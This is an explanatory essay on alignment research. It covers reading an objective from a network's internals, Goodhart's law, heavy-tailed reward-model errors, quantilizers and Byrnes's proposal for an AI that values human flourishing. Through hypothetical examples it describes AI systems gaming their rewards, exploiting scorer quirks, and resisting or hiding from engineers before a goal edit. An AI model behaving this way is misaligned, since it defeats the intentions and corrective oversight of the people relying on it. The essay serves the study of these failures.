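# Predicting what follows when an objective read from inside a neural network is strongly optimized

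## What it means to read an objective inside a network, and what the reading leaves open

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, not only what it outputs. Some researchers in the field hope to find a network's objective in its internal workings. Even if they read the objective correctly, they would still need to work out what the world would look like if a very capable system pursued it as far as it could. Predicting that outcome may be much harder than reading the objective.

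### Concepts, probes and search

Suppose a *neural network* controls a household robot that tidies a kitchen. The network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights, adds them up and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well on a large set of examples. The robot's network takes in a camera picture and outputs arm movements. The numbers its units compute for a given picture are its *activations*, which change from picture to picture while the weights stay fixed.

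In the course of training, the network may come to compute something that runs high when the counters are clear and the plates are in the cupboard, and low when they are not. This is a *learned concept*. No programmer defined tidiness; the network has a stand-in for it because the stand-in helped with the task. To find it, researchers can train a *probe*, a small model that detects a concept from the network's activations. They collect a few thousand pictures of kitchens, ask people to mark each one tidy or untidy, record the activations for each picture, and fit a formula such as

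score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. If the score also sorts kitchens that played no part in the fitting, the probe has picked up something real in the activations. A probe is one way to build a *read-out*, meaning any function that takes internal activations and returns how strongly a concept is present. The *training range* is the kinds of situation on which people or algorithms taught and checked a concept or a score: here, ordinary kitchens in ordinary homes.

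The robot is using *search* if it predicts the result of each plan it could follow, scores the results and carries out the plan with the highest score. Its plans might include loading the dishwasher, pushing the dirty pans into the oven or carrying everything out to the yard. If the scores come from its own learned concept of tidiness, that concept is the robot's *internal target*, the thing represented inside the network that its choices tend toward. An objective of the form "more of this learned concept", with no explicit formula behind it, is a *concept-level objective*. The concept can be as modest as tidiness or as ambitious as human flourishing.

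### Retargeting the search

If a network contains both a concept and a search process, an engineer might connect them by hand. John Wentworth, a researcher in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the name "Just Retarget the Search". The engineer would find the internal concept that corresponds to what people want the system to aim at, and the internal process that searches for plans. They would then rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that score well on the concept. For the robot, this means locating its concept of tidiness and the machinery that compares plans, and connecting the two.

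Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, choosing the right target, from inner alignment, getting the system to aim at it. A robot rewarded for tidy kitchens, for example, might end up aiming at something that merely accompanied the rewards, such as dishes being out of the camera's view. Wentworth argued that setting the target directly would eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave the choice of target as hard as before.

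He made two assumptions. The first is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning about the same world arrive at much the same concepts. If so, an AI will have its own internal concept of human values, its user's intentions or some other suitable target. Wentworth's yearly account of his research, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), gives the example of a gas in a box. The molecules collide chaotically, and any uncertainty about their positions and speeds grows until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, still help to predict anything. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to describe the gas by those quantities. It is far from obvious that tidiness resembles the energy of a gas in this respect, and human values are a harder case. One commenter on the update objected that concepts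 like love and humour may come naturally only to minds built like ours.

The second assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search, a process that accepts any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. Wentworth relied on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the term *mesa-optimization* for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. The argument is roughly that training tends to favour compact solutions, and a single planner that serves many tasks takes up less of a network than a separate routine for each.

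Wentworth did not think the scheme was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. If people aim such a system at a target that is not quite right, he wrote, it is "game over". He wanted a target that fails gracefully and a system competent enough to preserve that target as it replaces old concepts with new ones. He also suspected that finding the target would involve composing a description in the network's internal language more than picking out a ready-made concept. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in that language than "human values".

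He has kept to the idea in both *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) and the update of December 2025, which propose that researchers look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then retarget the search to it. The update also calls research on how networks represent the structure of their surroundings a "wide open" area. So by his account, the reading that the scheme depends on was still some way off.

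Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, commented on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that he thought the idea was an interesting baseline but preferred more complicated schemes for two reasons. First, they can use weak interpretability tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, one debater could point out that the other is thinking about pathogens, even if nobody can read a whole objective. Second, they do not need the system to contain a retargetable search, which Shah thought the systems that matter would probably lack. He said that expecting one was a very specific claim, given how little anyone knows about the structure of intelligence. Search also takes a lot of computation. A network limited to 10^15 arithmetic operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might choose the best of ten plans, or of a million, but the result would then depend mostly on how it generated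 those plans, so changing the target used to compare them might have little effect.

Wentworth answered that Shah seemed to have in mind brute-force search, which lists candidates and checks each one. Efficient search uses heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and there are general methods for producing them. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze yields the heuristic of trying corridors that are closer to the exit in a straight line. The same heuristic works for any start and finish in that maze. Shah doubted that this would carry over to a system that only ever pursues one goal, and asked why training would not fill its search with shortcuts specific to that goal.

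Shah had been imagining a system that *is* a search for one fixed goal, while Wentworth had been imagining one that *contains* a search and calls it repeatedly on smaller problems, much as a person planning a holiday also plans a route to the airport. Wentworth wanted to change the goal of only the outermost call and leave the inner calls free to serve it. Shah agreed that this was plausible and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail in such a system, though he was unsure where "concepts" would sit in it. He still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they trained on, with search in a minor role. Given perfect tools for reading and editing a brain, Shah expected that the method would not work on an adult human, while Wentworth expected that it basically would and that the result would be quite unlike a normal person.

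Another commenter made Shah's point more concrete with the chess program Stockfish. Its search could be given a new goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible, but the heuristics that make the search fast and the tables of solved endgames are designed for winning and would have to be rebuilt. Someone replied that such specialized systems would not be the general ones that pose most of the danger. Neither side had measurements from a trained network, and the exchange clarified the disagreement more than it resolved it.

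The disagreement matters for prediction as well as for control. An observer who knows the internal target can predict most of where the system is heading if a powerful general search mainly determines its behavior. If the plan generator mainly determines it, the observer also needs to know which plans the generator tends to produce. A robot whose generator only proposes washing, wiping and putting away will never reach a bizarre kitchen, however highly its concept of tidiness would rate one.

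### Four questions about a reading

A claim to have read a system's objective runs together several claims that call for different evidence.

1. Have researchers located the concept?
2. Does the concept drive the system's behaviour?
3. Within the training range, does it mean what they think it means?
4. Outside the training range, what does it favour?

Locating a concept inside a network is hard, even when the network plainly has the information. *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a detailed physical model of a forest, which contains everything there is to know about trees. The model could predict the forest perfectly without anyone being able to say which parts of the model correspond to trees. A probe is an attempt to find the mapping between one concept and the parts of a network that represent it.

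A successful probe does not show that the system acts on what the probe detects. The robot's network might represent tidiness only because tidy kitchens have fewer obstacles, while the robot's aim is to finish early. The natural test is to raise or lower the relevant activations and see whether the robot's behavior changes.

Within the training range, researchers can work out what the probe detects by checking carefully. If most of the tidy kitchens in the collection were photographed in daylight, the probe may be detecting daylight rather than tidiness. They can test this with tidy kitchens at night and filthy ones at noon. This is tedious, but such cases exist and people can judge them.

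Even if all of this has gone well, a kitchen with no food, no utensils and no people, its surfaces bare and its door sealed, may well get the highest tidiness score of any kitchen the robot could bring about. The top-scoring state among those an optimizer can reach is a *favoured state* of the objective. The answers to the first three questions don't rule out the empty kitchen. "Few things on the surfaces" and "everything where its users can find it" agree about nearly every kitchen in the collection, so the labels don't determine which of the two a network learns. The two disagree about a kitchen with no things and no users. The problem can also lie in the robot's concept itself, in which case a probe that reports the concept perfectly will still report that the empty room is very tidy.

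This fourth question is central to what follows. It matters more because a search can take systems outside their training range, so they don't leave it only by accident. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 proposal listed edge cases as an open problem, arguing that concepts will meet them both because an advanced system keeps learning new things and because it may consider inventive plans that lead somewhere unfamiliar. A commenter on the 2025 update argued that how people extend their values as they learn and reflect depends on how human minds are built, so an AI wired to the human concept could not be expected to extend it the same way.

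### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the idea a simple formal setting. A system has possible states s, and the people in charge want states with a high *true value* G(s). They can't observe G well enough to act on it, so they optimize a *proxy* M(s) instead, keeping only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c makes the selection stricter.

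*Optimization pressure* is how far selection moves the outcome from what it would have been otherwise. One rough measure is the number of candidates searched. Choosing the best of a million plans applies far more pressure than choosing the best of ten. The paper builds on an earlier list by Garrabrant and separates four ways pressure can break the link between a proxy and the true value.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, choosing the highest M also favors errors that raise the score. The kitchen with the top score is probably tidy, but probably a little less tidy than its score suggests, because glare on the lens hid some crumbs. This effect occurs with every inexact proxy, but it is the mildest of the four because, in the simple model, a higher score still means a better kitchen on average.

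Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the world into states where the proxy no longer tracks the true value. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The learned relationship between proxy and true value may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change past some boundary, so that the true value G equals the proxy M plus x up to a value a, and M plus y beyond it. A robot that clears objects off a kitchen counter makes the kitchen better until the counter is clear, but makes it worse if it then starts removing the stove.

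Causal Goodhart happens when an optimizer acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. Clean kitchens often smell of lemon, so a robot that scores kitchens by smell can raise the score by spraying lemon scent instead of washing the dishes.

In adversarial Goodhart, a different agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. For example, a teenager who earns pocket money whenever the robot's camera detects a tidy kitchen learns to hide the mess under the sink.

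"Adversarial" also has a second meaning that is easily confused with this one. An *adversarial input* gets a high score by exploiting an error in the scorer. For example, someone could alter the pixels in a photograph of a filthy kitchen, too faintly for a person to notice, until the read-out scores it as spotless. The kitchen is still filthy, and a second look would expose the error. The bare, sealed room is different because the camera works, the picture is accurate, and the room really does have the property the robot learned as tidiness, so a second look would only confirm its score.

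Adversarial inputs and extremal Goodhart are different in principle, but they can coincide when the optimizer itself picks the input. Suppose the robot searches over every kitchen arrangement it could physically produce and ranks them only by score, regardless of why a score is high. If the best arrangement that is actually tidy scores 9, and strips of foil laid across the counters trigger a quirk of the network and score 12, the robot will choose the foil. The result is an extreme state, far from any kitchen in the training range, and it also exploits an error in the scorer. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the scorer. If the scorer is the robot's own internal target, the foil's high score is an error only relative to what people wanted, because the network contains no truer standard of tidiness.

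How likely a search is to find the foil depends on which plans it considers, so Shah's point about where plans come from applies here too. It also depends on how strongly the objective is optimized. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization starts to do harm, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Even if that is correct, it concerns *when* an objective fails, and researchers might still learn a good deal about *what* it favours. For example, they could establish that the robot's concept ranks an empty room above every working kitchen without knowing how many plans the robot would have to compare before it proposed an empty room.

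## Small models of what happens at the top of an imperfect score

A strong optimizer's effect on the true value depends on how the score and the true value are related at the very top of the score's range. A few small mathematical models show how much this effect can vary between scores that look equally good on ordinary cases.

### A rare answer with the highest reward

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) works through an example in which a language model can give only three answers to a prompt. Each answer has an acceptability, the probability that people would find it acceptable, and a spurious score for some other feature that the reward also favors, such as a confident tone. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

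| Answer | How often the original model gives it | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer C is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. An ordinary check of the reward would not reveal this. Across the answers the model usually gives, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, because A scores higher than B on both and C hardly ever appears.

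Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *reward model*, a network trained on human comparisons, scores the answers, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In Gans's example, average acceptability starts at 0.743. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the model comes to give answer C almost every time, and the average falls to 0.4.

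Extremal Goodhart occurs on a very small scale when an engineer draws several answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Average acceptability rises to 0.84 with four draws, then falls to 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with a hundred. From nineteen draws onward, it is lower than with a single draw.

The example also shows how easily a prediction can fail. If the weights were 0.62 and 0.38 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, answer A would score 0.634 and answer C would score 0.628, so A, the best answer, would win. Researchers whose reading of the objective was off by two hundredths could name the wrong winner, even with a reading that was nearly perfect on A and B. Researchers who had the exact weights but had never seen answer C would also predict the wrong winner.

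### When the error has nothing to do with the true value

With more candidates, it helps to treat the error as random. Let each candidate's proxy score be

M = G + E

where G is its true value and E is an error that is independent of G, so knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Suppose both follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. Then the expected true value of a candidate is half its score. A candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. If the error's standard deviation is ε instead of 1, the expected true value is M/(1 + ε²). This is regressional Goodhart.

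Whether a higher score continues to indicate a better candidate depends on the error's distribution, particularly its *tail*, meaning how quickly the probability of very large values shrinks. A normal distribution has a light tail. The chance of a value at least 20 standard deviations above average is less than 1 in 10^88. A *heavy-tailed* distribution's tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 20 about once in 8,000 candidates.

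If G keeps its normal distribution and E has this heavy tail, nearly every candidate that reaches a score of 20 does so through a large error, and its true value is ordinary. Candidates that score at least 3 have an average true value of about 1.3. The average falls to 0.3 for those that score at least 10 and to 0.03 for those that score at least 100, which is close to the average without selection.

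*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that G and E are independent and that G has a finite average. It also assumes that the error is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of G must also be lighter than the tail of E by more than a factor of t, in the sense that t^p · P(G > t) / P(E > t) shrinks to zero as t grows, for some power p above 1. Under these conditions, the average true value of candidates that score at least t returns to the average true value of all candidates as t rises.

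They also prove a result in the other direction. The expected true value grows without bound as selection gets stricter if the true value G has a finite average but no upper limit, and the error E is independent of G and has a tail that shrinks fast enough. Fast enough means that P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this tail condition, but exponential errors do not, because their tail shrinks by the same factor at every step.

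El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases in between. When the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected true value rises to a plateau. They call this weak Goodhart, because further optimization neither helps nor harms. If the error instead follows a power law, like the 1/x³ example, the expected true value rises and then falls back toward 0.5, the average for a random pick. They call this strong Goodhart, because past a certain point the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated among the top candidates.

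When the true value and the error both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true value does, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the highest scores. If the error does, optimization eventually does harm, but the harm may start only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, strong Goodhart appears only when selection keeps about the best one in four million candidates, so a test with a million candidates would not reveal it. Harm can start much sooner when the true value is bounded. Their rough rule for that case is that a correlation of 0.99 between the proxy and the true value is enough to safely select the top 14 percent, but no smaller fraction. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

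"Harm" in these cases means losing earlier gains. As long as the error is independent of true value, selection can't push the average true value below that of a random pick, because a candidate with a higher true value is always at least as likely to pass the threshold. The three-answer example did fall below its starting point, so its errors can't be independent of acceptability, and indeed the worst answer has the largest error.

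The outcome can be much worse when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls without limit. Kwa and colleagues give a milder case in which every tail is light. The true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre candidates with large errors, and the expected true value of the top scorers goes to zero.

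Staying close to ordinary behaviour is not always a safeguard either. The penalty in RLHF is usually based on KL divergence, an average of how much more or less likely the trained model is to give each answer than the original model was. Suppose the original model's chance of giving an answer with a reward above x falls as 1/x³, and the trained model gives answers with rewards above a million once in every 100,000 tries. The average reward goes up by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 because the model behaves normally the rest of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, however small the allowed divergence, and that they need not be any more useful than the original. They do not prove that training would find one, and think it is more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow.

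Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models available in 2024 to see which kind of tail real scores have. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers written by a language model. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random text fragments were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough for the trick with rare, enormous rewards to work. This is some evidence for light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light tails would also not rule out a loss of quality. Earlier experiments had found quality falling as models were optimized harder against reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality.

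### A good thing that turns bad outside the training range

A score can also fail with no random error at all. Suppose the household robot scores a cluttered kitchen by the number x of boxes of things it has carried out, so the proxy is u(x) = x. For the family that lives there, the true value is

v(x) = x − x²/40

The first boxes contain junk, and later ones contain things the family uses. The training range is 0 to 4 boxes. At 4 boxes the proxy is 4 and the true value is 3.6, so within that range the true value is never more than 10 percent below the proxy. The true value peaks at 10 when the robot has removed 20 boxes, then falls to zero at 40 boxes and −150 at 100.

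The family's ratings would have given little warning of the bend unless there were thousands of them. Suppose the family rates 100 kitchens spread evenly over the training range, and each rating is typically off by 1 point. To look for a bend, researchers fit a curve of the form a + bx − cx². The true c is 0.025, but the estimate of c has a standard error of about 0.084, more than three times the true value. They would need roughly 4,500 ratings to bring the standard error down to half of c.

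Detecting that the curve bends would still not show whether it later turns down. Suppose a second family owns only junk, and its true value is 20(1 − e^(−x/20)), which levels off near 20 and never falls. At 4 boxes, the true value is 3.63 for this family and 3.60 for the first. At 100 boxes, it is 19.9 for this family and −150 for the first. Even if researchers knew the true curve was one of these two, they would need around 40,000 ratings from the training range to tell them apart with any confidence. If other curves are possible, no amount of data from 0 to 4 boxes is enough, because two families could agree exactly up to 4 boxes and disagree from the fifth on. A single rating at 40 boxes would separate these two families, since one would rate that kitchen at about 0 and the other at about 17.

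This is a simple case of extremal Goodhart. Researchers who had read the objective could easily predict that the robot would remove every box it could reach, but they could not tell from the ratings whether the family would be pleased.

### Scores that leave something out

The boxes go wrong because the score ignores their contents. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of a score inevitably does harm. It describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, where more of each is better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot's score rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and the robot maximizes this score within the constraint.

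If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the score includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The floor might be tolerable, though, so the main theorem needs another condition. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be *compact*. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result becomes either impossible or worse than that level. When this condition holds, then for any incomplete score and any level of utility, however bad, optimization is guaranteed to end below that level if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete score can be maximized without this guaranteed loss. The condition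 holds whenever utility and cost are both sums over the separate attributes, each attribute has diminishing returns relative to its cost, and raising an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the score. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible state has 5 of each and a utility of 20. Maximizing the score gives about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. The floor at zero limits the loss, which could be catastrophic only if some attribute could fall far below zero.

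This theorem is more useful for prediction than the models with random errors, because researchers can use it to work out which parts of the world will suffer. If they knew that a read-out ignored privacy, and that privacy competed for resources with something the score rewarded, they could expect very little privacy at the optimum. But the theorem assumes that the score completely ignores the omitted attribute. A learned concept of human flourishing might respond at least weakly to most of what people care about, and the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem also assumes that the attributes draw on shared resources. If the robot could make the kitchen tidier without taking time, space or anything else from other things, leaving those things out of the score would do less damage.

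Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot could hold the omitted attributes fixed, though it is hard to see how it could do this for attributes nobody has listed. Or people could keep updating the score as the world changes. This second remedy works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the score, and does not interfere with the updates. People must also know which attributes matter most at each stage.

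### Choosing from the top instead of choosing the top

Another way to limit the damage is to optimize less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 10 percent when q = 0.1.

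This gives a guarantee even if nobody knows where the score is wrong. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the ordinary distribution, and c(a) the harm it does beyond what the score accounts for, which is zero or more. The top fraction contains a total probability of q, so picking within it multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most

Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

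and the sum on the right is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times the ordinary harm on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Taylor showed that no strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

The three-answer example illustrates the guarantee. If the original model's answers are the ordinary distribution, picking from the top half by reward gives an average acceptability of 0.88, which is better than any of the draws described earlier. Picking from the top tenth gives 0.80. Answer C then appears 20 percent of the time, exactly 10 times as often as in the original model, so the bound can't be improved here. Picking from the top 2 percent (q = 0.02) leaves only answer C.

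The same arithmetic also limits the benefits. If people would hit on a brilliant plan once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. In the kitchen, if people never remove more than 4 boxes, neither will the quantilizer. It gets a true value of at most 3.6 when 10 was available, although it also avoids −150. The guarantee weakens if ordinary behaviour is dangerous. A disaster that ordinary actions cause once in a million tries could happen once in 10,000 with q = 0.01. Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If a system makes ten choices, each from its top tenth, a harmful sequence can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that their behaviour depends on how their designers specify the ordinary distribution.

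The derivation also assumed that c(a) is never negative. *When to use quantilization* points out that in Taylor's original setting, whatever the score leaves out can make things worse but never better. The argument for trusting the ordinary distribution is that people may forget to include some failures in a score, but should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for a robot that clears kitchens, but less convincing for actions whose distant consequences nobody has observed.

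### Finding out which model fits a read-out

Accuracy on ordinary examples would not show researchers which of these situations they were in, because all of these scores can do well there. A read-out has an advantage over a list of human ratings because researchers can compute it for states that nobody has rated. They can therefore search for the highest-scoring states and see how far these lie from the training range. If these states look like good ordinary cases, the model with independent normal errors may be close enough. If they look like kitchens with 100 boxes missing, people have to judge them directly, because a curve fitted to the ordinary range is not reliable there. The search also has to cover the states that the optimizer could reach, including rare ones like answer C.

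To measure the errors, researchers would need people to judge candidates at several levels of score, with enough candidates near the top to show the shape of the tail, where the largest errors lie. They would also need to find out whether large errors are more common in bad candidates than in good ones, because that determines whether optimization only loses its gains or makes results worse than they were before.

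Researchers could look for things the score omits by changing one thing at a time and watching the read-out. If they empty the fridge and the tidiness score stays the same, the score does not count food, at least in that kitchen. They would then have to work out whether food competes with something the score does count, and how bad things could get without food. If they planned to rely on a quantilizer, they would also need to estimate how much harm ordinary behaviour already does, because the quantilizer's guarantee only limits expected harm to a multiple of that amount.

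## A proposed AI that values its own concept of human flourishing

Nobody has managed to write down a score for how good a future is, so some researchers would rather use a concept that an AI has already learned. The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute. In 2023 he described how engineers might find the concept of "human flourishing" inside an AI's network and make the AI value it above everything else. He called this a plan for "mediocre alignment" because he hoped for a future much better than the present but had no plan for reaching the best possible one.

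Nobody has built this agent, so predictions about it rest only on arguments. The proposal still closely matches the problem of predicting what happens when a concept is strongly optimized, because engineers would read the objective from the network's internals and a system more capable than any person would then pursue it.

### How the edit would work

Byrnes had in mind *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical AI with general abilities at or above the human level and learning algorithms like those a brain runs during a lifetime. Its *world-model* learns how things work and produces thoughts, including plans and imagined scenes. Its *value function* gives each thought a number for how good it seems. Experience normally keeps changing these numbers, just as a child who feels sick after eating too many sweets comes to find the idea of sweets less appealing.

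The AI first learns from a lot of human language. It will pick up the concept of human flourishing because it needs the concept to understand people who use the phrase. Engineers then find the activations that correspond to the concept and edit the value function to give them an extremely high value. To be safe, they might set the value of everything else to zero. From then on, the AI judges each plan by how strongly thinking about it activates the concept.

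As a simplification, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted sum over the concepts that make it up:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v is the value of a concept and w is its weight, or how prominently it figures in the thought. If flourishing has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0, the value function V equals the weight of flourishing in the thought, so the AI's internal target is its concept of flourishing. A plan to build a hospital, in which flourishing has a weight of 0.7, scores higher than a plan to build a car park, in which it has a weight of 0.1.

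*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), a later essay by Byrnes, compares this with Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be in two separate learned structures, so that engineers can edit one without the other, while Wentworth expects a single structure for both. The essay adds a step after the edit, in which engineers would either switch off the process that updates the AI's desires or restrict it so that the desire for flourishing never fades and no other desire grows comparably strong.

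Byrnes compares this AI to a person who becomes a devoted fan of the moon after hearing their idol call it wonderful. The fan might gaze at the moon for hours, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. They might also collect moon-themed trading cards, because thinking of a card involves thinking of the moon. Similarly, an AI that values human flourishing might fight to keep it from disappearing, and might also put some value on pictures of it.

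Byrnes chose flourishing over two better-known targets. One was *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Byrnes said he could picture people flourishing but could not tell whether a given scenario matched coherent extrapolated volition. An AI that works by matching patterns needs a concept it can match. The other target was the AI's own sincere helpfulness. To find that concept, engineers would have to identify when the AI is being sincerely helpful, which looks the same from the outside as pretending. They can find the AI's concept of flourishing by watching how it responds to other people.

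Byrnes said he didn't know what the AI would do. He described the concept of human flourishing as a loose bundle of associations whose details are complicated and hard to predict. He also expected the AI to reflect on what it cared about, which adds uncertainty. He thought it was at least plausible that the result would be good, or even great.

### Failures that Byrnes concedes

The engineers could identify the wrong concept. Suppose they play videos to the AI and record which activations appear whenever somebody says "human flourishing". Those activations might represent a person saying the words, and an AI that valued them could work toward a world full of people repeating the phrase. Byrnes wanted researchers to study when the activations occur and what they connect to before making the edit. He also thought the AI must understand that videos are not the real world, which might require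 some training in a robot body. Careful work on ordinary cases could catch errors like these.

Another failure could occur even if the engineers found the right concept. People might one day change their bodies and minds so much that they no longer fit the AI's idea of a human. The AI might prevent those changes, no matter how well the changed people would live. Byrnes agreed that this could happen and expected many more problems like it.

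Subgoals are also a problem for an AI that values only flourishing, because it has no direct reason to do things like recharge its battery. It could reason that a charged battery will help it increase flourishing, but no real system can work out every useful habit from scratch each time. Byrnes thinks brains solve this by spreading value from goals to whatever helps achieve them. If keeping a to-do list repeatedly helps with something a person values, the list itself starts to feel worthwhile. An AI would probably need a similar process, but its code wouldn't label values as means or ends, so on reflection it might decide that it cares about the means for their own sake.

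Byrnes answers that a subgoal usually ends up with less value than the goal it serves, so flourishing has a decent chance of remaining the AI's most valued goal. He hopes only that the AI's good feelings toward flourishing will not be crushed entirely. Even if that works, researchers who had read only the flourishing concept would know less and less about what the AI valued as its habits accumulated.

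Timing is also a problem. Engineers must make the edit after the AI understands flourishing but before it can resist them or hide its thoughts. Byrnes hoped there would be a gap between these two points and suggested keeping the AI isolated during it.

He was more confident that the AI would not deceive itself into believing that flourishing was everywhere. It would have to plan the deception, and it would judge that plan by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to be brainwashed into thinking that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon, because the real moon would be no better off.

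A commenter objected that people fall into this trap all the time. For example, someone who values harmony among their friends may avoid every argument, let resentments build up and insist that this is harmony. If a person's whole concept of the moon is a white circle overhead, the paper circle satisfies them. Given their current values, they will even resist correction, because a distant rock is much harder to protect than a piece of paper. Byrnes accepted that an AI built to his plan could fail in some of these ways. His argument explains why the AI would keep its concept, but not why it would replace a shallow concept with a better one. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent would look for weak points in its own goal.

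### When the parts of flourishing come apart

The hardest question Byrnes raised about his plan is what happens when the things we call flourishing, which usually occur together, no longer do. The essayist Scott Alexander calls this "the tails coming apart". For example, people who are good at mathematics tend to be good at physics, but a country's best mathematician is rarely its best physicist. Alexander applied this idea to morality, where theories that agree about everyday life can recommend very different futures.

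An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the plan. Enjoyment, health, friendship, achievement and freedom go together in ordinary flourishing. In the example, people have rated each of these in three towns, and we can guess the ratings for four worlds that a very powerful AI could create. A learned concept might combine the ratings in many ways. Three of the scores below weight one rating at 0.6 and each of the others at 0.1. The last score is the lowest of the five ratings.

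| Place | Enjoyment, health, friendship, achievement, freedom | Mostly enjoyment | Mostly achievement | Mostly freedom | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor town | 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Average town | 5, 5, 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Thriving town | 7, 8, 7, 7, 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7 |
| Everyone in a drugged bliss | 100, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 61 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Minds that do nothing but research | 0, 10, 0, 80, 0 | 9 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
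| A private planet for each person | 5, 10, 0, 5, 60 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 38 | 0 |
| Richer and more varied human lives | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

All four scores put the towns in the same order, so comparing any two towns would not show which score the AI had learned. But the best world is very different under each score. It is one of drugged bliss under the first, endless research under the second, and solitary planets under the third. Only the fourth score, the lowest rating, is highest for the varied lives that most people would probably choose.

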